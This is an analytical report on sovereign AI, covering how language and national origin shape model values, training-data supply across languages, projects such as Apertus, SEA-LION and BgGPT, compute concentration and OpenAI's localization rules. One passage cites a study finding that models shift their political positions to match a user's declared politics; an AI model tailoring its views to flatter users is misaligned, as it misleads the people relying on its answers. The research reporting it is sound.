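The language of a question affects moral and cultural answers less consistently than it affects answers about governments. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three American models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two AI judges scored the advice from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first).

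To isolate the effect of language, Jeripity Venkata compared prompts that named the user's country in English with prompts that named it in the local language. In the local language, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 0.14 points toward the group, Gemini 2.5 Flash moved 0.14 points toward the individual, and GPT-5.4 showed no significant difference. If text in a language simply carried its speakers' values into a model, all three should have moved in the same direction.

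*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a test of cultural sensitivity in seven countries, with almost identical averages for local-language and English prompts, 47.48% and 47.54%. Models did better in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, but better in English for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. One possible reason is that much detailed commentary on non-European societies is in English. With so few countries and such small differences, this explanation is tentative.

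### Objections to the surveys

Because models' survey answers are sensitive to wording and format, careful researchers ask the same question in many ways. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave one model a series of Saudi and American identities and tried eight versions of the request. The difference between the two nationalities had the same direction in all eight. Such repetition is fairly good evidence for the direction of a difference, but weaker evidence for its exact size.

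Rewording also does not account for models that adapt to the user. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a paper by researchers in Brazil, reports that models moved left or right to match a user's declared politics. A test that doesn't describe the user gives the model's default score, which may not hold in conversations where the model knows more about the person.

National averages also hide disagreement among people in the same country. Asseri and Asseri found that changing the assigned age affected the answers about as much as changing nationality. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected answers from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Models imitating these communities gave less varied answers than the participants and disproportionately reflected particular subgroups. A model could therefore match a country's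 average and still represent many of its people badly.

Haslett and colleagues partly avoided this by comparing models with individual participants instead of a single national profile. This method keeps the disagreement among participants in the data, but it cannot show whether a model can represent both sides.

The hardest objection to answer is that stated values may not predict behavior. Even among people, Yao and colleagues found that participants' general value profiles only weakly matched their priorities in concrete situations. In Jeripity Venkata's test, the models' advice favored the individual 0.76 points more than survey answers from the users' countries did. The gap was largest on women's careers (1.85 points) and reversed on challenging a manager, where the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers. Japan was the only country whose users got advice less individualist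 than its survey answers.

Those numbers need some caution because they treat a judge's score for a piece of advice and a national survey average as points on one scale, and the survey questions do not always fit the dilemmas. For example, the test compares advice on arranged marriage with attitudes to divorce. The contrasts between topics are probably more reliable than the overall average. They support the general finding that American models lean individualist, but also show that a single individualism score would be a poor guide to a model's advice at work. The test included no Chinese models, so it cannot show whether origin matters more for advice than for survey answers.

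### National models and their own publics

India provides the most direct test of whether national models resemble the people they are meant to serve. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for Indian languages with six global ones, including GPT-4o and two Llama models. One test used 94 survey questions on which Indian and American opinion diverged. Other tests covered values in the World Values Survey, knowledge of customs, and everyday etiquette.

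The Indian models were no closer to Indian norms than the global ones. An average American respondent was a better guide to Indian values than any Indian model. Some of the Indian models are foreign models trained further on Indian text, and in some cases that training left them less aligned with Indian culture. Prompts designed to bring out Indian cultural knowledge made almost no difference.

The researchers also asked 115 Indians to write short texts, such as an essay on a favorite festival, with suggestions from an Indian or a global model. Both kinds of model introduced Westernized or exoticized writing, which makes it less likely that the survey result is an artifact of multiple-choice questions. But the Indian models were small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters, and a frontier model trained in India from scratch might do better.

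Similar results come from other countries. GPT-4o matched or beat models such as Mistral, Qwen2 and South Korea's HyperClovaX on how well answers fitted local norms, according to *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025). The test measured understanding of customs such as taboos and dining, so it is weaker evidence about opinions.

The Arab models in Buyl and colleagues' study are the best candidates for an exception because they differed so much from Western ones. But the researchers did not compare any model with a survey of the public in its home country. The values of Jais and Silma could differ greatly from those of Western models without resembling those of people in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh.

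A model's national origin may affect its cultural knowledge more than its values. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compares how well models answer culture-specific questions in the local language and in English translation, so it measures what they know about a culture, not whether they share its opinions. Answering in Chinese gave Chinese models an advantage of 0.79 on the study's ability scale, compared with an average of 0.48 for all models. Models from the United Arab Emirates gained 0.94 in Arabic, where the overall average was slightly negative. French models were an exception, gaining 0.32 in French, less than the overall average of 0.42.

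On present evidence, national models do not generally match the values of their own country's public more closely than the leading American models do. Evidence is limited outside India and China, and comparisons with leading Chinese models are even scarcer.

### Why models resemble each other

Developers may build similar models because they train on similar text, even if their datasets don't overlap. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined three families of open models trained mostly on English text: OLMo 3 and Pythia from the United States, and Falcon 2 from Abu Dhabi. They chose these families because their datasets did not overlap, then measured whether the political documents in each dataset supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or tighter limits on migration.

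The pretraining datasets leaned the same way on all eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.96. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by ratios from 1.66 to 2.55. The positions in the data closely matched those in the models' answers, with an average correlation of 0.88. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, and none proves that the data caused the answers. But the results suggest that a developer in the Gulf who collects English web text will get much the same political mix as one in Seattle.

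This is evidence against the fifth premise of the data-silo argument, that shared text does not erase national differences. About half of the text on the internet is in English, by one estimate that Haslett and colleagues cite, and localization rules do not keep that text from Chinese developers. But Ceron and colleagues did not examine Chinese-language data, and the studies of state media suggest that Chinese text would show different politics.

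Evidence that models converge by training on each other's answers is weaker. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on output from GPT models, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Haslett and colleagues speculate that training a model on another model's answers may copy values along with skills. Such copying can be incomplete, since the Llama model that DeepSeek retrained on R1's output produced far fewer political falsehoods than R1 did. Researchers could test for copied values by training identical models on answers from two sources with known differences in values, then giving them the same survey.

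Similar post-training could also matter, because developers in both countries train models to be harmless. Avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire measures as care, the category on which models differed most from Chinese participants. In OLMo 3, the only family for which Ceron and colleagues had data from every training stage, the main post-training examples leaned further left than the pretraining text and contained stronger positions on five of the eight policies. But the model already leaned in the same direction before post-training, so post-training probably strengthened its positions more than it created them.

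## How local data affect the languages a model speaks well

Local text seems to do little to give a model local values, but a model can't learn to write good Amharic without Amharic text. If keeping text inside a country affects AI models, the effect should show up in how well they speak that country's languages. The size of the effect depends on how much text in a language exists outside the country and how far training on other languages can make up for the missing text.

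### How much text each language has

English accounts for 49.7% of the websites whose language is known, according to W3Techs (2026), followed by Spanish at 6.1% and German at 6.0%. Its share of documents is a little lower. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, classed about 40% of the documents in Common Crawl as English. They filtered the rest into FineWeb2, an open dataset of about 5 billion documents. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, the technical report on Switzerland's national model, list its contents by language. Some examples:

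| Language | Share of FineWeb2 documents |
|---|---|
| Russian | 13.26% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 12.66% |
| German | 9.36% |
| Dutch | 2.93% |
| Indonesian | 2.04% |
| Hindi | 0.45% |
| Bosnian | 0.42% |
| Bengali | 0.31% |
| Malay | 0.19% |

Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers and Bosnian a few million, yet the dataset has almost the same number of documents in each language. This is probably partly because many Indians write online in English, or in Hindi with Latin letters, which the dataset counts separately.

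Most languages have far less text available for training. The FineWeb2 dataset covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 of them have at least 10,000 documents. In 70% of the combinations, more than half of the documents come from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. A model that learned a language from such data would probably handle scripture better than practical documents such as tax forms.

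Gujarati accounts for 0.0127% of pages in a 2026 crawl and Amharic for 0.0046%, according to Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, a report that software compiled from Common Crawl's statistics. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less certain, because the software found speaker counts for only seven of the 122 language codes below 0.1%.

### Tokenizers, filters and raters

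Some languages also get less out of the text they have. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that its designers build from a sample of text. Common English words usually get a token each, while words in a rarer script may break into several pieces. The usual measure is fertility:

$$f = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of words}}.$$

As an invented example, suppose that $f$, the average number of tokens per word, is 1.3 for English and 3.9 for another language. A 1,000-word letter then takes 1,300 tokens in English and 3,900 in the other language, so a company that charges by the token charges three times as much for it. A model that can process 65,536 tokens at once can fit about 50,000 English words but only 17,000 in the other language. In training, 20 billion tokens contain about 15 billion words of English but only 5 billion of the other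 language, so the model learns from less text.

The amount of information in a word varies by language. One Turkish word, for example, often expresses what takes four words in English, so comparing translations of the same passage is a fairer test.

Developers also filter junk out of web text, and they designed many of the rules for English. A limit on average word length that works for English can throw out good German, whose words are longer, or good Chinese, whose words are shorter. Penedo and colleagues adjusted such limits for each language automatically. Small test models trained on the resulting dataset beat those trained on earlier multilingual datasets in 11 of 14 languages. Datasets that specialists had built by hand for a single language still produced better models in some cases, so local expertise has some value even when the text is public.

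Identifying the language of a text is another difficulty. If a small language resembles a large one, a classifier can add text in the wrong language to the small language's collection, and this text sometimes makes up more than 90% of the collection.

Post-training needs people who can write good answers and judge bad ones, and small languages have few of them. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has perhaps 60,000 speakers. Hernández-Cano and colleagues assembled 46,923 Romansh examples for post-training, but people had translated only 139 of them specifically for that use. About 96% were dictionary lists or exercises in distinguishing the language's written varieties. The team used Alibaba's Qwen3 to filter automatically matched sentence pairs for quality. A national archive of old newspapers would not have solved the shortage of people, but the team might have solved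 it by paying Romansh speakers to write and judge answers.

### What other languages contribute

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public study of how much training a model on one language helps it with others, with 774 training experiments on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

To measure transfer between two languages, researchers trained a model on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. They then trained another on an equal mix of the target and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the target language as well as the first model did. If the second language had no effect, the mixed model would need 84 billion tokens, because only half of its text is in the target language. The second language helped if the model needed fewer tokens than that, and hurt performance if it needed more.

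English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, and French for 16. Languages that share a script or a family generally work better together, as with Spanish and Catalan or Indonesian and Malay. Between unrelated languages, the benefit is often one-sided. Urdu and Pashto did poorly with every partner.

Withholding one country's text has less effect when developers can train on a closely related language. FineWeb2 has more than ten times as many documents in Indonesian as in Malay, so a foreign developer without access to Malaysian archives could still improve its model's Malay with Indonesian text. The model would miss Malaysian facts and usage, but much of the grammar and vocabulary would carry over.

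Adding languages can also make a model worse at the ones it already covers, because its capacity is limited. Longpre and colleagues estimate that covering four times as many languages, with no loss in any of them, takes 2.74 times as much training text and a model 1.4 times as large, or about 3.8 times the computation. Each language needs 32% less text of its own because the model also learns from text in the others. A large developer can therefore add languages without making its model worse at existing ones, but the computation required rises almost in proportion to the number of languages, which gives the developer a commercial reason to skip those with few paying users.

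### An archive of five billion tokens

If a language has 20 billion tokens of open text, and its national library and public broadcaster hold another 5 billion unreleased tokens, adding this text would increase the supply by a quarter, though its value depends on who is training the model.

A developer can reread scarce text, with diminishing returns. If there are $U$ different tokens and the model reads $D$ tokens in all, Longpre and colleagues treat this as equivalent to reading the following amount of fresh text, when $D$ is larger than $U$:

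$$S(D;U) = U\left[1 + \frac{1 - e^{-\lambda(D/U - 1)}}{\lambda}\right].$$

The parameter $\lambda$ sets how fast rereading loses its value. With $\lambda = 0.1$, chosen for illustration, a model trained only on this language would get these amounts, in billions of tokens:

| Tokens read in training | Worth without the archive | Worth with the archive | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 71.8 | 74.4 | 3.5% |
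| 400 | 190.1 | 219.2 | 15% |
| No limit | 220 | 275 | 25% |

In a short training run, the archive hardly matters, because training on the open text four times is nearly as good as training on new text. It matters more in a long run, once further repetition of the open text adds little. The gain is at most 25% for any value of $\lambda$, and even a 25% gain reduces the model's prediction error by much less than 25%, because error falls slowly as the amount of text increases.

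Now suppose a model reads 15 trillion tokens in all languages, including the same 80 billion in this one. The formula counts each token in another language as a fraction $\tau$ of a token in the target language. If $\tau$ is 0.01, again an invented value, the other languages are worth about 150 billion target-language tokens. The archive then raises the total from 221.8 billion to 224.4 billion, or about 1%. If the other languages helped only a tenth as much, the gain would be about 3%.

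The formula predicts average error, which mostly reflects fluency. It doesn't measure whether the model knows facts that appear only in the archive, such as how a village dispute ended in 1974 or what farmers call a local pest. More English text can't supply these facts. An archive could therefore greatly improve a frontier model's answers about the country while leaving its grammar almost unchanged.

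The same study suggests that this country should adapt an existing model rather than train one from scratch. In tests on eight languages, further training of a multilingual model gave better results than starting from scratch up to somewhere between 144 billion and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. With 25 billion tokens, the national developer would have to train on all its text about six times to reach even the lower figure. The test models were small, and with a stronger starting model, adaptation would probably remain the better choice for longer. Adaptation makes the national project dependent on whoever supplies the starting model, even if the project provides all the added text itself.

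### Apertus published its Swiss text

Two Swiss technical universities and the national supercomputing centre trained Apertus from scratch and released it in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used 15 trillion tokens from 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the tokens non-English, and published the data recipe along with the weights. To respect site owners' wishes, they left out pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, even if an older crawl had collected the pages legally. This removed a fairly small share of the text, about 8% of the English and 4% of the rest.

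The team separately collected about 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss material, mostly court decisions, with some parliamentary debates, Swiss websites and Romansh text. It published this collection for anyone to use but left it out of the first version's pretraining to keep that stage as neutral as possible. A foreign developer could therefore pretrain a model on Swiss data that Switzerland's own model had not used in pretraining.

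The results were mixed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with Meta's Llama 3.3, both with 70 billion parameters. The translation scores below are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Romansh into German | 44.7 | 35.6 |
| German into Sursilvan, a regional form of Romansh | 15.2 | 11.9 |
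| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2% | 74.3% |

Even the small Apertus beat the much larger Llama at translating standard Romansh into German, with a score of 41.3. Some of this advantage may come from post-training exercises that resembled the test. The Swiss model's advantage in the local language did not extend to facts about Switzerland. Llama did better on those, probably because it was better at recalling facts in general.

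Apertus is further from the best commercial models than from Llama 3.3, which dates from 2024. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates in Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that the model was about two years behind the best American ones at launch. The 1.5 release of July 2026 added 2 trillion training tokens to the large model and 4 trillion to the small one, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). A Zurich agency that tested the release told Swissinfo that the gap had narrowed but remained. The canton of Ticino has nevertheless chosen Apertus to translate administrative documents, a task where multilingual skill and data protection matter more than programming or mathematics. The makers of Apertus say they never meant it to compete with private frontier models.

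### SEA-LION adapts Chinese models

Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project builds on other developers' models. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that the project made version 4 by taking Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, and training it on another 100 billion in Southeast Asian languages. The regional text added about 0.3% to the original amount. The resulting model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on a Southeast Asian benchmark.

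AI Singapore, which runs the SEA-LION project, also handled the evaluation. The ranking leaves out closed models, so it cannot show whether SEA-LION is better at Indonesian than ChatGPT or Gemini.

The May 2026 version relies even more on Alibaba. AI Singapore's model documentation, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, reports that the developers trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate the output of a much larger one on prompts for the region, then merged models, with no further pretraining. This method can only work well if the larger Qwen already handles Burmese or Thai competently, which suggests that a global developer's model had learned much of the region's languages without a Southeast Asian government's help.

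Singapore shares its text as well as its models. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* reports that this text totals over 1 trillion tokens in 13 regional languages and dialects. Indonesia's Sahabat-AI and others have built on the SEA-LION project, which has also adapted a version of Apertus.

### Malaysia and Bulgaria keep data at home

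Malaysia took a different approach with ILMU, a model that the conglomerate YTL developed with Universiti Malaya and launched in August 2025. Its builders trained it from scratch, using licensed Malaysian sources such as educational and government materials, and stored all the training data in the country. Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia's AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*, a commentary by a former fellow at a Singapore research institute, describes this approach as more sovereign but also more expensive. It cites ILMU's launch partners in e-commerce, media and telecommunications as a sign of success, but gives no test scores.

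There is more evidence for Bulgaria's BgGPT. Martin Vechev, founder of INSAIT, the Bulgarian institute that developed the model, has said that its data are stored and processed within the country. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2024 test on school exams from the education ministry, in which BgGPT sometimes beat ChatGPT and Llama models, especially those of similar size. That comparison is now two years old. BgGPT's developers also started from foreign open-weight models, first Mistral 7B from France and later Google's Gemma 2, so the model is not wholly Bulgarian even if its data stay in the country.

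These four projects differ in budget, base model and date as well as in what they did with their text. They show that a country can get useful results whether it shares its text or keeps it at home, but none shows that keeping it at home makes the national model better. An archive is just as useful for training when others can also read it. Exclusivity can make competing models worse in the language, which may help the national model find customers but doesn't improve it.

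### Keeping language data or sharing it

The case for keeping text within a country rests partly on fairness. Companies copied the writing of people around the world without asking or paying, and now sell some of them access to the resulting models. A country cannot take back an archive once it gives it away, so it loses its chance to ask for money, a discount for schools, or a say in how a model handles the language. Fulcrum calls quality data "the currency for success" and urges domestic developers to make local text central to their strategy.

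A developer would pay a country no more for its text than the extra profit it expected from improving its model in that language. In the worked example, the archive added only 1% to 3% to the text available to a large model, so its price would depend mostly on the facts found nowhere else. Meta wanted European posts enough to argue with regulators over them, but Europe is a rich market. Speakers of a small language in a poor country have the least bargaining power, though they would probably gain the most from better models.

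Countries with related languages might get better terms for access to their text by negotiating together, since a buyer could otherwise go to a neighbouring country instead. Latam-GPT, a joint project of 60 institutions in 15 Latin American countries, shows that such cooperation is possible, though it aims to train a model rather than sell access to text.

The opposing argument is that localization keeps languages out of the models most people use. If Malaysians mostly use ChatGPT or Gemini, withholding Malay text makes those models worse for them, and they recover the loss only by switching to a local model that is good enough. The companies lose much less, since Malay is a small part of their business.

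Localization laws, however, explain little of today's gaps between languages. Existing laws barely restrict public web text, and most of the languages with the least text in FineWeb2 have little text online to restrict. Repealing every localization law would not produce more web pages in Amharic, fix tokenizers that split Amharic words into many pieces, or recruit people to rate answers. The laws could matter more for material that was never on the web, such as call-centre recordings, official correspondence and conversations with chatbots. As developers use up the public text in a language, these sources will become more valuable, and the argument that localization limits how well models speak that language will become stronger.

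A country has options between releasing everything and releasing nothing. It could license an archive for training on condition that the developer publishes its results in the language. It could also keep the archive and publish good test questions, which would let foreign developers find their models' mistakes. For a language with few speakers, a good test might be the cheaper way to get a large company's attention.

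### State custody and community control

Speakers of a language may not see the state as its owner, though both sides of this debate tend to treat it that way. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has run the best-known alternative to state ownership. In 2018 it asked people to record themselves reading phrases in te reo Māori, the Māori language, and about 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition. It declined to hand them to outside companies, and shares its data under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which requires that any use benefit Māori.

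Māori data governance rests on the idea that data from or about Māori should be subject to Māori authority, including over what the New Zealand government does with them. A localization law would require the recordings to stay in New Zealand without giving Māori this authority, so a ministry or an Auckland company might still use them against the speakers' wishes. Te Hiku could store an encrypted copy in Australia without losing control over who trains on it.

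Community control also has limits. Te Hiku's refusal protected its own recordings but could not keep Māori out of foreign models. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper, released in 2022, was trained on web audio that included about 1,400 hours labelled as Māori. It is also not always clear who may represent a community, particularly when its language has millions of speakers in several countries.

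The difference between the two kinds of control matters most where a government distrusts a minority. Recordings of a minority language can train both a health service's telephone line and software that lets police search intercepted calls. A law that keeps the recordings in the country makes them easier for the police to obtain.

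## How control of chips, servers and model weights shapes national models

A country that has collected its own text must still train a new model on it or retrain one that somebody else has released. The data-silo argument holds only if countries can train their own models and shared base models don't erase the differences between the results. Many countries can now afford to train a modest model, but almost nobody outside the United States and China trains frontier models, and many national projects start from foreign weights.

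### Three things called local computing power

People use "local compute" for arrangements that give a country very different amounts of influence over a model.

A foreign company's finished model can run on a server inside the country. OpenAI offers this through its programme for governments, OpenAI for Countries, in which partners help finance domestic data centres that can run its models. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 18 partnerships under the programme in June 2026. About half involved Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, and six dealt only with education.

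Running ChatGPT in Abu Dhabi instead of Virginia can keep conversations in the country, but it doesn't change the model's values. The probability that a model gives answer $y$ is

$$p_\theta(y \mid s, x),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's weights, $s$ is the operator's standing instructions and $x$ is the user's message. The server's location does not appear in the formula. If the company copies the same weights to a local data centre and leaves its instructions and filters alone, the model will answer questions about divorce or Taiwan as it did before. A government could persuade the company to change the instructions, but it could do that with the servers in Virginia too.

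A second arrangement lets local developers train models on servers that a foreign company owns or operates. Amazon wholly owns its European Sovereign Cloud through German subsidiaries, and only EU residents operate it. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed projects from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists a $3.54 billion project in Abu Dhabi, where Oracle runs a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for the government. Developers who rent these servers can choose their own training data, so this arrangement can produce a national model. But the foreign company may change its plans, as OpenAI did when it shelved its Stargate project in Britain.

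In the third arrangement, a domestic institution owns and runs the hardware, so no foreign cloud company can end the project by cancelling a contract. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre trained Apertus this way, and the South Korean company SK Telecom bought its own Nvidia chips to train a national model.

Even when a country keeps its AI systems at home, the chips come from abroad. Nvidia supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. US export controls on Nvidia chips significantly delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. CNAS (2026) also observed in April that the United Arab Emirates' data residency rules had made its systems less resilient by limiting the use of backup servers in other countries.

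### Where the chips are

Since 2022, an estimated 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for every other country. These estimates are based on customs and production records and come from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of data from October and November 2026 by the research group Epoch AI. CNAS gives the United States and China a combined 90%, but its figure dates from June 2025 and covers only large clusters.

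A chip can be in one country and belong to a company from another, as with Microsoft's chips in Dublin. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership doesn't show who is training models, however, because most frontier developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

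Models are about as concentrated as chips. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 50 notable models from 2025 to the United States, 30 to China and five to South Korea. Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch's staff judge which models are notable, so these numbers are a guide to who is near the frontier rather than a complete count of models.

China has done well with much less hardware. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Smuggled chips make up some of the shortfall. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

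Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Epoch AI notes that US controls generally allow this, subject to restrictions on particular customers and uses. But China's data rules can make it harder. A Beijing developer that rents a cluster in Malaysia can transfer public web pages there fairly easily, but China's transfer conditions may apply to medical records or large numbers of chat logs. Those conditions favor keeping the data in China, where US controls make chips harder to get.

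### What a frontier model costs

The final training run for a frontier model, taken alone, costs less than press reports suggest, which tend to give the impression that only a handful of companies could pay for one. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification that a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), attributes to Anthropic. The largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of them.

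A rough calculation puts that number in context. Suppose one H100 chip performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. Both values are assumptions, but reasonable ones. A run of $10^{26}$ operations then takes

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 69 \text{ million chip-hours},$$

or about $208 million. It would occupy some 32,000 chips for 90 days. This agrees fairly well with Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch's estimates up to July 2026, which puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. In an earlier forecast, Epoch AI expected the largest runs to pass $1 billion by 2027.

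Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If 18% of those are outside the United States and China, other countries have around 3 million, nearly a hundred times what this run would need. But those chips are scattered among many countries and owners, and most are in use for other work.

The final training run is also a small part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which around $500 million went on the final training of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A one-gigawatt AI data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip.

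Leading companies spend those larger sums to stay ahead. A country willing to follow could skip many of the failed experiments, and Epoch suggests that a competitor that knows what works could replicate a result for a fraction of the original cost. But leading companies publish less than they used to. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset size or training code of several of their largest models, so a follower may have to rediscover many of their methods. South Korea's pledged AI spending would pay for many training runs, but most governments' AI budgets would not cover one year of a leading company's research.

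### Four routes to a national model

Governments have responded to these costs in different ways, and the table gives a real case of each. Its cost figures cover only chip time for the main training run, at the rates assumed above, and exclude salaries, data, experiments and the price of owning the hardware.

| Route | Case | Estimated chip time | What the country controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | A.X K1, South Korea | $5 million to $8 million | The training text, the weights and post-training |
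| Continued pretraining | SEA-LION v4, Singapore | About $40,000 | The added text, its copy of the weights and post-training |
| Post-training only | SEA-LION v4.5, Singapore | Not published | Its copy of the weights and the examples used in post-training |
| A provider's localized version | ChatGPT Edu, Estonia | No training by the country | Local course material, by agreement with the provider |

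**Training from scratch** gives a country the most control. A group led by SK Telecom released A.X K1 in December 2025 under a government programme. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The group used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for roughly 73 days, or 1.8 million to 2.7 million chip-hours. The full budget is undisclosed.

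A common rule of thumb is that pretraining takes $6ND$ operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens. For A.X K1 this gives about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a fiftieth of the $10^{26}$ in Kaplan's disclosure.

The Korean model's developers trained it from scratch, but probably used much of the same data as other developers. CNAS lists web pages, computer code, scientific text, books, Korean documents and synthetic data among its training material. Synthetic data can also pass on traits of the model that generated it.

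**Continued pretraining** takes far less compute. By the same rule of thumb, training on the 100 billion tokens that Singapore added for SEA-LION v4 took $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, compared with about $7 \times 10^{24}$ for Alibaba's original training of Qwen3-32B. Singapore has the weights and can keep running them whatever Alibaba does next, but it did not choose the text Alibaba used for the original training.

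Post-training alone usually takes little computing time and can still change a model's political answers considerably. For SEA-LION v4.5, Singapore chose the prompts, and a larger Qwen model generated the answers that SEA-LION was trained to imitate. The Swiss canton of Ticino also used only post-training, starting from the Swiss model Apertus, and its version translates confidential documents better than Meta's Llama Scout, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026).

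**A localized version** of an existing model requires no training by the country but gives it the least control. Estonia's students are testing a version of ChatGPT that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. OpenAI keeps the weights, and its partners cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. Governments that lack money may offer text instead. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Iceland traded high-quality data for access in a partnership to preserve its language.

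Of the roughly 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose that they build on an existing model. Fourteen of these use Meta's Llama, and three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Training from scratch is growing, but CNAS gives two figures for its share. The index counts 21 such projects in June 2026, about a third of the total, while CNAS's August commentary puts the share at about 40%. The figures may differ because of how the category is defined, since some projects both train from scratch and build on an existing model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026), a post by one of the index's makers, reports an earlier count of 40 projects that disclosed their method: 17 trained from scratch, 19 built on an open-weight model and four did both.

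National data has attracted much less investment than hardware. Only 5% of new projects in the first half of 2026 build datasets or data-sharing platforms, while 80% build infrastructure. If governments expected local text to give them distinctive models, more of them would probably pay to collect it.

### How far behind a borrowed model is

On 3 December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

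Other estimates are less favorable to open models. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results may better predict performance on new tasks.

On any of these measures, a country that builds on existing weights gives up less capability than one that trains a model from scratch. By one estimate, Apertus was two years behind at launch, and two-thirds of the from-scratch models in the CNAS index have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. A ministry that wants the best model it can own will usually choose someone else's weights, and increasingly those weights are Chinese.

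### What OpenAI will not change for a country

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) sets out the company's rules for national versions. It describes localized AI as speaking local languages, respecting local laws and reflecting "cultural norms and values". The last aim could cover almost anything, so the limits on localization matter more.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that sets out how its models should behave, includes "red-line principles" that apply to every deployment. Under these principles, OpenAI commits not to let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life.

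OpenAI sets stricter rules for products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localization may alter language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to omit something, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. ChatGPT must also identify anything added. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it will never use system messages in these products to intentionally compromise objectivity.

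Under these rules, a government could get ChatGPT to openly omit material from an answer but not to change its account of history. A Thai user might see a notice that ChatGPT had left something out because of the law against insulting the monarchy, while an American user would see the full answer. The answers would differ because of a content rule, even though the model weights were identical.

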